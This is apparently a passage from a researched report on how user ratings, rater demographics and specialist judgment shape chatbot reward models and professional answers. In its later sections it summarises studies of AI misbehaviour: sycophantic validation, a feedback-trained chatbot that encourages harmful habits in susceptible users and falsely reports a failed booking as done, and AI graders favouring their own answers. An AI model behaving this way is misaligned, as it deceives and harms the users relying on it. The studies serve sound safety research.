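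Meta's thumbs models undervalued clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many of them. Both errors came from how developers turned user behaviour into a score, so replacing casual users with experts would not prevent this kind of mistake.

Data from professionals can also be unsuitable for training. GitHub first trained the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant on internal pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended to leave unfinished code alone, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than a language model without the special training. Pull requests record finished work, but the tool had to help with work in progress. A chatbot trained on published court filings might have the same problem when helping lawyers with early drafts.

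Programming is also an unusually favourable case for user feedback, because faulty code often fails within minutes. But a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and Cursor's measure would count the flawed code as a success until someone noticed. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose, or an engineer who accepts a wrong load, may also not discover the error quickly.

### How much weight user feedback gets

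Company disclosures partly support the objection that user feedback is a minor part of modern training, next to checkable rewards, rubrics and AI graders. Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that, for the later Composer 2.5, the rewards in simulation covered task success and the brevity and elegance of the result. As described earlier, Meta's character team used thumbs ratings only to help choose training examples, and NVIDIA used users' prompts without their ratings in part of its training.

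OpenAI is the hardest case to judge. It has named several things it rewards but not their weights, and it hasn't said what the "primary reward signal" was in April 2025. Altman's memo suggests that the weight can change with the company's commercial position, so a figure from one year might not hold in the next.

Even a reward with a low weight can have a large effect on any habit that the main rewards neither encourage nor discourage. In Han and colleagues' middle version, hearts had a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 1.1, or about 9%. This nearly tripled the share of responses containing "bye", while the helpfulness score hardly changed.

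The same could happen with a professional question. If a program confirms that two answers give a safe dose and a rubric scores them equally, even a tiny weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings determines which answer training favours. If the rubric also gives credit for asking about the patient's liver, and only one answer does so, user ratings would need a much larger weight to favour the other. The share of training that comes from users therefore matters less than what the other rewards measure on medical, legal and engineering prompts, which none of these companies has published.

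## Who the raters are and how their judgments differ from specialists'

Raters can be unsuitable because they differ from a chatbot's users in age, country or politics, or because they don't know enough to judge the answers. Recruiting a more representative group helps with the first problem but does little for the second, because most of the public would probably not notice a wrong drug dose in an answer.

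### Small pools and national samples

Early preference datasets came from very few people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) compiled the demographics that developers had published. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 74% were under 35 and 58% were Asian; 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the United States. For an early Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all in the United States, gave more than 80% of the feedback.

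About nine in ten of OpenAI's respondents had a degree, and more than a third had a graduate degree. But a degree in one subject doesn't qualify anyone to judge answers in another, and the comparison has no figures on occupation.

Kirk and colleagues built their own dataset, PRISM, to widen the pool of raters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. The participants wrote their own prompts, read up to four answers at a time from a set of 21 models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The group was still 65% white, and 59% had a degree. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer international dataset, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

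Few of the PRISM prompts resemble professional work. The researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects, so abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up often. Health and wellness made up 1.4% of prompts, and the most typical of these were about things like running shoes and skin care.

The models' ranking changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the United States, and a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia. However, only 60 participants were born in Asia, and the order of the top ten models varied even between random groups of 100 people, so some of the regional changes may be due to chance.

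The choice of raters also affected who benefited. The researchers simulated letting random groups of 100 Americans pick one model for everybody, based on the scores they had given. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited other people less well than the models picked by representative groups. Casual users might likewise pick a model that suits professionals less well, but the PRISM data can't show whether they do, because they include employment status but not occupation.

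*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in careful recruitment. Participants talked to two unnamed models at once about a subject of their choice and then said which was better. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The analysis didn't control for topic, so some of the age difference may come from younger and older people asking about different things.

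Petrova and colleagues also asked participants to compare the models on separate qualities. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% a tie overall. So in at least 55% of comparisons, people picked a winner despite seeing no difference on trust, ethics and safety. The researchers suggest that the models may have been equally safe or that open-ended chat rarely tests this quality. Health was the most common subject, at about 13% of conversations, so some people may also have missed differences that a clinician would have noticed.

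### Raters can choose only from what they see

Meta's Community Alignment dataset shows a limit that affects specialists as much as anyone else. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had chosen three of the four to reflect different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country.

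They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers almost always favored secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Telling the model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

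The same problem could arise with the painkiller question. If neither answer includes a question about the patient's liver, a pharmacist's vote can't train the reward model to favour answers that do. A developer would need to find a specialist and also produce answers that differ in the ways the specialist cares about.

Zhang and colleagues used the more varied answers to collect 233,319 comparisons from the five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports that three-quarters of the English conversations began with one of 560 preset prompts covering common uses, such as a request for cafés in the Indian city of Pondicherry. A developer could therefore train on judgments from unusually representative samples and still have few that bear on professional work.

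### Background, topic and profession

People can disagree sharply about the same answer, so topic doesn't explain all the differences between raters. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which two or more participants had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. When one person rated an identical answer twice, the gap averaged 6 points. Most of these cases were greetings, though. Eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100, which suggests that they used the scale differently or wanted different things from a greeting.

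The topic of a conversation seems to affect the advice models give more than the user's background does. Neplenbroek and colleagues took conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, added a question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics or salary to the end of each, and recorded the answers of three open models. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two furthest apart was at most 5 percentage points on yes/no questions and $571 in recommended salary. Differences between individual conversations reached 50 percentage points and $20,000. The earlier conversation's topic predicted the answers better than the user's age, gender or other characteristics.

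This experiment measured how trained models respond to people, not how people rate models. But it does mean that if professionals and casual users get different advice, the cause may be what they had been talking about earlier in the conversation, rather than a reward model that learned the wrong preferences.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared how seven open reward models scored possible answers to opinion questions with how different groups of people had answered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending mainly on the reward model. But on US survey questions, the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. That description fits OpenAI's early contractors poorly, so a reward model's opinions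 may be a poor guide to who supplied its data. Opinion questions also have no right answers, which makes them a weak test of how a model would score a factual error such as a wrong dose.

Scale, a data-labelling company, gives its contributors free access to many chatbots and sometimes asks them to compare two answers. Scale's study *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a contributor's latest job title, taken from their résumé, helped predict which model they preferred.

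Adding raters' professions improved predictions of their votes, even after the researchers controlled for topic. The test statistic was 393 without that control and 305 with it, while chance alone would give about 209. But the average effect was small. If the test used all 108,176 comparisons in the dataset, adding profession improved the prediction of a typical vote by about 0.1%, for example from 50% to 50.07%. Differences can be larger in particular fields. Across 32,535 coding comparisons, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models much higher than other contributors did.

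Scale's data also show who asks questions on professional subjects:

| Subject of the prompt | Share from people in the profession |
|---|---|
| Health, all prompts | 11.0% |
| Surgical operations and recovery | 23.8% |
| Skin conditions | 2.9% |
| Law and policy, all prompts | 3.7% |
| Pleadings, motions and briefs | 16.6% |
| Citizenship, visas and border control | 1.5% |

About three in four prompts about surgery came from people outside the health professions, some of them presumably patients or students. If the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers, clinicians would have cast a minority of the votes even on this subject. These categories are broad, so clinicians' share could be much higher among the most technical prompts.

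The professionals' own questions were harder than the public's. A classifier labelled 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine and 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law as highly difficult. If doctors judged a random sample of the public's health questions, they would therefore give many opinions about sleep and exercise and few about surgery.

### Who votes on Arena

Anyone can vote on Arena, and LMArena, the company behind it, says the votes have changed how developers train models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast more than 240,000 votes, and the site's developers had found the crowd's votes highly consistent with expert evaluations. But the public knows less about the voters than about their prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 but lists no dataset fields for a voter's age or job.

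Arena's prompts are less casual than one might expect from a site open to anyone. Coding made up 26% of them, compared with about 4% of ChatGPT messages. Creative writing made up 12% and mathematics 7%. Some people also vote far more than others, and one session contained 118 votes. A developer that trained only on Arena votes would get many judgments about code, perhaps many of them from programmers.

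In November 2025 the site introduced a separate ranking for difficult prompts, called Arena Expert, along with eight rankings by occupation. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert rankings of 139 models as of December 1, 2025. Two of the leading models at the time were almost level in the general ranking and far apart in the expert one:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
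|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On Arena's scale, voters would be expected to pick Opus over Grok 49% of the time based on the general scores and 65% based on the expert scores. A hospital or law firm that chose a model by the general ranking would have missed this difference.

Versions of GPT-4o scored 18 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. A simpler explanation than OpenAI's training methods is that GPT-4o is an older model that can't reason before it answers. Models that can had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9. GPT-4o's drop would also fit the idea that OpenAI's heavy training on users' choices improved the model's appeal more than its skill. Google's small, open Gemma models did even worse, losing 33 to 70 points.

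LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a method for identifying "the toughest, most expert-level prompts from real users" for its expert ranking. Selecting prompts this way doesn't ensure that the voters are specialists. Someone who writes a hard question about kidney disease may be a specialist, but could also be a student who copied it from an exam paper and can't tell which answer is right.

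Developers have strong reasons to tune models to Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that a few companies could test several versions and withdraw scores they didn't like. It estimates that Google received 19% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20%. In the researchers' experiments, even limited additional Arena data raised a model's score on ArenaHard by up to 112%. ArenaHard draws its questions from Arena's prompts, so the result shows how much a model can learn about Arena's questions and tastes, but not whether the model got worse at medicine or law.

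The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the public ranking also differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, changed its rules, and said it would add the downloadable version to the site. Until then, potential users could learn little from the ranking about the model they could get.

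### What people reward without specialist knowledge

On average, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100, and the importance of answers that reflected their own values at 54. But these stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers.

Kirk and colleagues also examined how an answer's visible features related to its score. Scores were 2.7 points higher for each extra 100 characters and 7.2 points higher for answers with a list. Answers that ended in a question scored 2.6 points higher, while refusals scored 9 points lower. Meta's thumbs models, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions, but many of the PRISM questions may have been offers of further help, which don't require an answer. All the features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so a reward model that only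 counted characters and lists would predict these people's preferences poorly.

Tone can also hide errors. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, which found that human raters give too little weight to factual errors and that an assertive tone biases their judgments. This matters most when a rater has no other way to check the answer.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A reward model trained on those laypeople's preference for clarity could therefore favour the less complete answers. However, laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered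 them more accurate. There were few raters, and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, so these patterns could easily change in a larger study.

Clarity also matters, because an answer that a patient can't follow may be useless to them even if it is perfect for a physician. A developer would want to reward clarity for both, but might accept less of it for the physician if the answer is more complete.

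In mental health, laypeople often disagree even with one another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had lay raters and clinically trained raters judge how far chatbots' replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. Agreement between laypeople was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement of 0.27, a developer would need to average about 11 lay ratings per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. With agreement of 0.08, the developer would need about 46. Even then, the average would reliably measure what laypeople think, which could differ from what is good for a distressed person.

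### Where specialists disagree

Specialists agree closely on some questions and hardly at all on others. The table gives results from four studies. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the specialists judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot had appropriately refused a simulated emergency patient | Kappa 0.90 |
| How well AI answers handled cases from NEJM Healer, a clinical training tool | 77% |
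| How far an emotional-support reply endorsed | Kappa 0.40 |
| Which action to take when clinical values conflict | Kappa 0.24 |

The first result comes from *SycoEval-EM* (2026), in which two clinicians each read 95 conversations, and the second from *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026). The third, from *What Users Cannot See*, is uncertain, with a range from 0.04 to 0.64. The fourth comes from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which asked 25 physicians to choose an action in 50 cases. Some pairs of physicians made the same choice in 82% of cases and others in 38%.

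Whether more labels will help depends on why raters disagree. Suppose two physicians choosing between two answers agree 77% of the time, and differ only because of careless mistakes. If their mistakes are independent and equally common, each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A majority vote of three such physicians would be right about 95% of the time, so a developer can remove most of this kind of error by paying for three opinions.

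Suppose instead that one physician gives more weight to a patient's wishes and another to the chance of a longer life. A third physician could break the tie, but the disagreement would remain. The reward model would learn whichever view is more common among the physicians the developer happened to hire and apply it to everyone. This is the same hidden-context problem within a single profession.

The type of question probably matters in other fields too. Engineers can calculate whether a beam will carry a load, so they should agree about as well as the clinicians who judged refusals. Lawyers who advise a client whether to settle or go to trial have to weigh risk, cost and stress, and may disagree as much as the physicians with conflicting values. Financial advisers face both kinds of question, since rules determine the tax due on a sale but advisers have to judge how much risk a retired couple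 should take.

AI graders could extend scarce specialist judgments to more cases, if they reproduced those judgments well. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Claude's scores on the NEJM Healer cases agreed with physicians' 82% of the time, more often than the physicians agreed with one another. But on a set of well-known diagnostic cases, GPT-5's scores averaged 59%, while the physicians' averaged 74%. A developer would have to check a grader against specialists on each kind of task.

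AI graders did worse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where specialists compared AI tools' answers to questions from clinical practice. The graders generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but not on the order of the rest. The rank correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. Picking the best tool is enough for someone choosing what to buy but less useful for training, where a reward model also has to rank the mediocre answers correctly.

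Graders may also miss particular faults. In *SycoEval-EM*, the panel of three AI judges agreed almost perfectly with the clinicians on whether a chatbot had given in to the patient. But the panel never labelled a conversation as avoiding the issue, while the two clinicians applied that label to 5% and 11% of conversations. A chatbot trained on the panel's verdicts could learn to avoid hard requests because the panel wouldn't penalize it for doing so.

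When values conflict, AI graders could also narrow the range of views in the labels. The 12 language models in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* agreed with one another in 60% to 92% of cases, but with individual physicians in only 28% to 76%. Replacing a varied panel of physicians with several AI graders would make the labels look more consistent, partly by leaving out views that physicians hold.

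### Paying for specialist judgment

Developers now pay for much more specialized raters than the general contractors of 2022. *Free user votes replace paid raters*, a note from Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Mercor finds doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to evaluate AI for $50 to $100 an hour. Prolific's participants in the two large studies of public preferences earned £9 an hour. Mercor has also developed its own benchmarks, APEX, in which experts grade professional tasks instead of saying which answer they prefer.

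Lambert gives $500,000 as the price of a smaller data contract. At Mercor's rates, that would buy 5,000 to 10,000 hours of specialists' time, before any vendor fee. If a careful comparison takes 15 minutes, that is 20,000 to 40,000 judgments, or about 7,000 to 13,000 pairs of answers if three specialists judge each pair. Those pairs would be divided among medicine, law, finance, engineering and any other fields. Arena's votes cost nothing, and consumer products collect far more ratings. Sacra expects the market to split between paid expert networks and free voting.

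Specialist raters can recognize errors that most users would miss, but only if each question falls within their expertise. A cardiologist is a layperson when comparing two contracts, and may be no better than anyone else at judging answers about an unfamiliar area of medicine. Specialists also need suitable prompts, answers and instructions. Without these, a developer could pay them $100 an hour for judgments that don't draw on their expertise, such as which reply sounds friendlier.

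The size of the specialist workforce doesn't show how much specialists influence a finished chatbot. For example, OpenAI released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

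## Training experiments on whether habits from casual chat carry over

Casual users' tastes affect a nurse or a lawyer only if training carries those tastes over into the answers professionals get. To find out, researchers would have to change only the training data and test the resulting chatbots on professional work.

### The ideal experiment

Researchers would train three reward models from the same language model, each on the same number of comparisons, say 100,000, with casual chat making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data. They would use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot, with the same prompts and settings. Specialists would then grade the three chatbots' answers to real questions from medicine, law, finance and engineering, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one.

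Raising the casual share of a fixed total of 100,000 comparisons from 10% to 90% also cuts the professional comparisons from 90,000 to 10,000, so worse professional answers might only reflect a shortage of professional examples. In further runs, the researchers would keep 10,000 professional comparisons and add varying amounts of casual chat. If professional answers got worse as the casual chat increased, the casual data would be causing the harm. Trained annotators could then rejudge the same casual answers for accuracy, which would show whether the harm came from the prompts or from the people who first judged the answers.

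A large developer could afford the grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of safe answers from 90% to 87%, the researchers would need about 1,800 graded answers from each of two chatbots. At 15 minutes an answer and Mercor's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $45,000 to $90,000. Reward models can also be tested directly, for example with the 1,026 expert-annotated cases in *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which combine medical images and text.

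No published study appears to have all these parts. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts had real feedback and a control, but no specialists graded the answers. The developers of an open model at the Allen Institute for AI came closer to varying the mix, as they describe in *Olmo 3* (2025). They started with 100,000 examples of mathematics, code and science problems, then added up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time:

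| Data added | Average of nine tests | MMLU (exam questions) | GPQA (graduate science) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 52.4 | 31.0 | 35.4 |
| Chat, from WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 58.3 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| Multilingual prompts | 41.9 | 54.4 | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| Safety prompts | 40.9 | 53.8 | 30.1 | 31.7 |
| Prompts with precise instructions | 45.9 | 64.1 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

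Adding chat raised the average score but lowered the coding score. The other three additions also lowered the coding score, so the loss probably has little to do with chat in particular. The total amount of data also grew. The model learned to imitate answers written by another AI model, so users' opinions of answers played no part.

The same was true when the team moved on to preference training. It tried several mixes of prompts and kept the best. WildChat supplied 40,701 of the 200,000 prompts in the final mix, more than any other source. But because the preferred answer always came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, the experiments test the effect of what users ask about, not of which answers they prefer.

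### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes a model less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's answers in a warmer style. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail.

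The researchers trained four open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o itself to imitate the rewritten answers. They asked each model questions with known answers before and after the training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 8.4 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They rose by 5.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 points on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract.

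What users wrote about themselves changed the gap between the warm and original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Mentioning the stakes, whether high or low, left it at 7.4 on average, which is no evidence that a nurse could make a warm model more careful by adding that a patient's safety depended on the answer.

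The gap was also wider, at about 11 points, when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. Professionals do this too, for example when a doctor asks a chatbot to confirm a wrong diagnosis.

Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone doesn't explain the results. Warm answers were shorter on average, but error rates still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length. Using a system prompt to tell three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

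The warm models' scores on MMLU and a set of mathematics problems barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who relied on these scores alone could release a warm model without noticing that it had become less accurate on medical questions. Meta's social characters did lose points on such benchmarks, but that comparison had no matched control.

The researchers chose warmth as the training goal and used no consumer feedback or reward model. The rewritten conversations included equal shares of factual, technical, creative and advice requests, along with refusals and a miscellaneous group. The experiment therefore shows that warmth can reduce accuracy when a developer trains for it on every kind of prompt, but not that warmth learned in casual chat spreads to medical answers. Rewriting only the casual conversations and leaving the technical ones unchanged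 would have tested whether it does.

### What people reward in personal advice

A separate question is whether people's ratings would push a model towards validation in the first place. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom most people online had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

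Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. But after the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

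Tone mattered much less. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded human and friendly or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on how participants rated its quality or how strongly they felt they were in the right. The warm answers in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment combined a friendly tone with validation, and the validation may be what caused the errors. If so, making a chatbot's tone more neutral would do little to reduce errors if it still validated users as much.

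These ratings are fairly close to a thumbs-up, since ordinary people were judging advice about their own lives soon after receiving it. But the researchers didn't train a model on them. There was also no neutral reply to compare against, so the ratings may reflect dislike of disapproving replies as much as a preference for approving ones. People may also want something different at work. A lawyer preparing for trial has good reason to value a chatbot that finds the weak point in her argument, because the other side will look for it too.

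Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 existing models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Training on ratings like these could explain the difference, but so could other factors, such as the text the models first learned from.

### When only some users are affected

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that did train a chatbot, a small Llama 3 model, on user feedback, although another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process.

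In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few susceptible users rewarded encouragement to carry on. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. The trait that identified susceptible users could be arbitrary. In one version, they liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to go by favourite colour.

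This result is partly reassuring for professional users. A question full of clinical terms is at least as clear a clue as a favourite colour, so a chatbot that learned to flatter people in companionship chats could still answer a doctor carefully. The result also fits the theory that a flexible model can learn different standards for different kinds of prompt.

The same separation can hide harm. If 2% of users get harmful answers nine times in ten and everyone else gets none, only 1.8% of all answers are harmful. Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A fault that affected only pharmacists would be just as hard to detect in an average over all ChatGPT users.

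Chatbots can also misjudge who is asking. In one version of the experiment, half the users were susceptible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. A nurse who asks about a painkiller in everyday words could get the answer meant for a casual user.

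The harm sometimes spread beyond the setting where the chatbot had learned it. A chatbot trained in a setting that rewarded risky advice also began telling users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help. Even when such data made up 75% of the training set, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the benchmark scores.

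Williams and colleagues designed these settings so that harmful answers would earn high ratings, and the gullible users simulated by a language model may not behave like real people. The experiment shows what training can do when feedback is this bad, but it doesn't measure how often real feedback is this bad. Sharma and colleagues found no comparably strong effect when they tested an Anthropic reward model.

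### How general reward models do in specialist fields

A good score on a general test doesn't guarantee a good score on other tests. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that one judge model did well on RewardBench but poorly on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge and reasoning. For professional use, the most detailed results come from law.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal training wrote criteria for a good answer and checked which answer in each pair was better. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to act as a judge, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time. Models trained specifically as judges or reward models picked it between 62.6% and 78.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

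However, the best judges in the test are far larger than the reward models. Their results look different if one compares each reward model with the language model it was built from. The table does this for three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series:

| Underlying model | Accuracy when prompted as a judge | Accuracy after general preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
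| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

General preference training appears to have improved legal judgment in all three cases. An older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, almost the same as the underlying model. The comparison is imperfect because a prompted judge writes out a verdict, while these reward models only produce a score. Skywork's training data are also a large, curated collection, not a sample of casual chat. Still, nothing here suggests that general preferences made the models worse at law.

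A lack of legal knowledge may explain more of the gap. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 was 3 points behind Claude at judging analyses of facts and evidence, but 15 points behind on questions that required knowing the law. If a preference for casual answers were the main problem, the model would probably have done badly on both.

Training on legal data gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B as a reward model on 39,000 legal comparisons, it scored 73.0%, lower than when they only prompted it. The same data raised an older Qwen model from 65.8% to 72.6%. Showing Qwen3 8B a correct reference answer, without training, raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

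A better reward model also led to slightly better legal answers. The researchers had a small model write four answers to each question and had different judges pick one. The average score on two legal benchmarks was 51.0 without selection, 52.4 with the Skywork model based on Qwen3 as the judge, and 54.3 with the best judge they tried.

Reward models don't necessarily do best on everyday prompts either. *DualEval* (2026) tested how often two reward models predicted which response won the human vote on arena prompts. A public model was right on 71% of mathematics prompts, 60% of generic ones and 57% of coding ones. A proprietary model was right on 88%, 74% and 74% respectively. Each figure is based on a few hundred votes at most, and the voters weren't necessarily specialists.

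### When politeness weakens a reward model

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, come closest to testing how a social preference affects a reward model's judgment of professional advice. They started with the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 799 pairs of answers, one sound and the other plausible but harmful. The model scored the sound answer higher in every pair.

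They then trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the label always favoured the more polite one. After this training, the model scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, with large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 22% |
| Law | 13% |
| Home repairs and safety | 11% |
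| Sports | 10% |
| Careers | 9% |
| Technology and security | 6% |
| Finance | 3% |
| Relationships | 2% |

No label had favoured a harmful answer. The sound answer's average lead also shrank from 37 points to 3, so another reward could outweigh it more easily unless a developer rescaled the scores.

The damage was worst in medicine, the subject of the training pairs, but it reached law as well. Whether training on leisure chat would cause similar damage in medicine remains untested. Puri and Prakash also did not train a version to prefer blunt answers, the equivalent of Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, so they can't rule out that retraining on any narrow preference would have the same effect. And they trained only on synthetic pairs, whereas a developer would normally mix ratings for politeness with many other comparisons, including some that reward accuracy.

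The effect of openly harmful labels carried over much more strongly to other fields. When the medical labels favoured the harmful answer, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial ones. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. Consumer ratings are far less consistently wrong than these labels, but the result shows that a reward model can carry a preference from one profession's questions to another's while still scoring well on a general benchmark.

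### Results that point the other way

Training on chat or emotional conversations can also improve performance on other tasks. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a Chinese preference dataset, compares preference training on one kind of data at a time. Training on chat alone gave an overall score of 4.97, compared with 4.76 for mathematics and 4.72 for code. Mixing the kinds of data worked better than using any one alone. These scores are broad, though, and a model could improve on them without getting better at specialist work.

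More capable AI judges may cope better with a mixture of subjects. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested AI judges with written guidance developed on particular kinds of task. How much the guidance helped on other tasks depended strongly on their similarity to the original ones. A single set of guidance covering several subjects still helped stronger models, but weaker models had trouble following its many conditions and did not benefit.

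*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes a reward model that scored higher on RewardBench, a general test, after training on counselling conversations. Before the training, it often preferred answers that complied with dangerous medical requests, such as a request for instructions on removing a spouse's appendix at home. Afterwards, it was more likely to prefer answers that steered the user towards safer help.

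Counselling conversations can be as personal as companionship chats, but the preferences in this dataset reflect professional standards of care rather than the ratings of people looking for company. The standard behind the ratings may therefore matter more than the subject of the conversation. However, refusing a request for home surgery depends more on caution than on medical knowledge, so the improvement doesn't mean the reward model got better at spotting a wrong dose.

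## Reweighting preference data towards professional use

A developer whose preference data contain too little professional work can *reweight* the data, changing how much each record counts, without collecting more. The developer can sample some records more often than others or multiply each record's loss by its own weight. Either way, the developer first has to decide what mix the data should match.

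### Choosing a target

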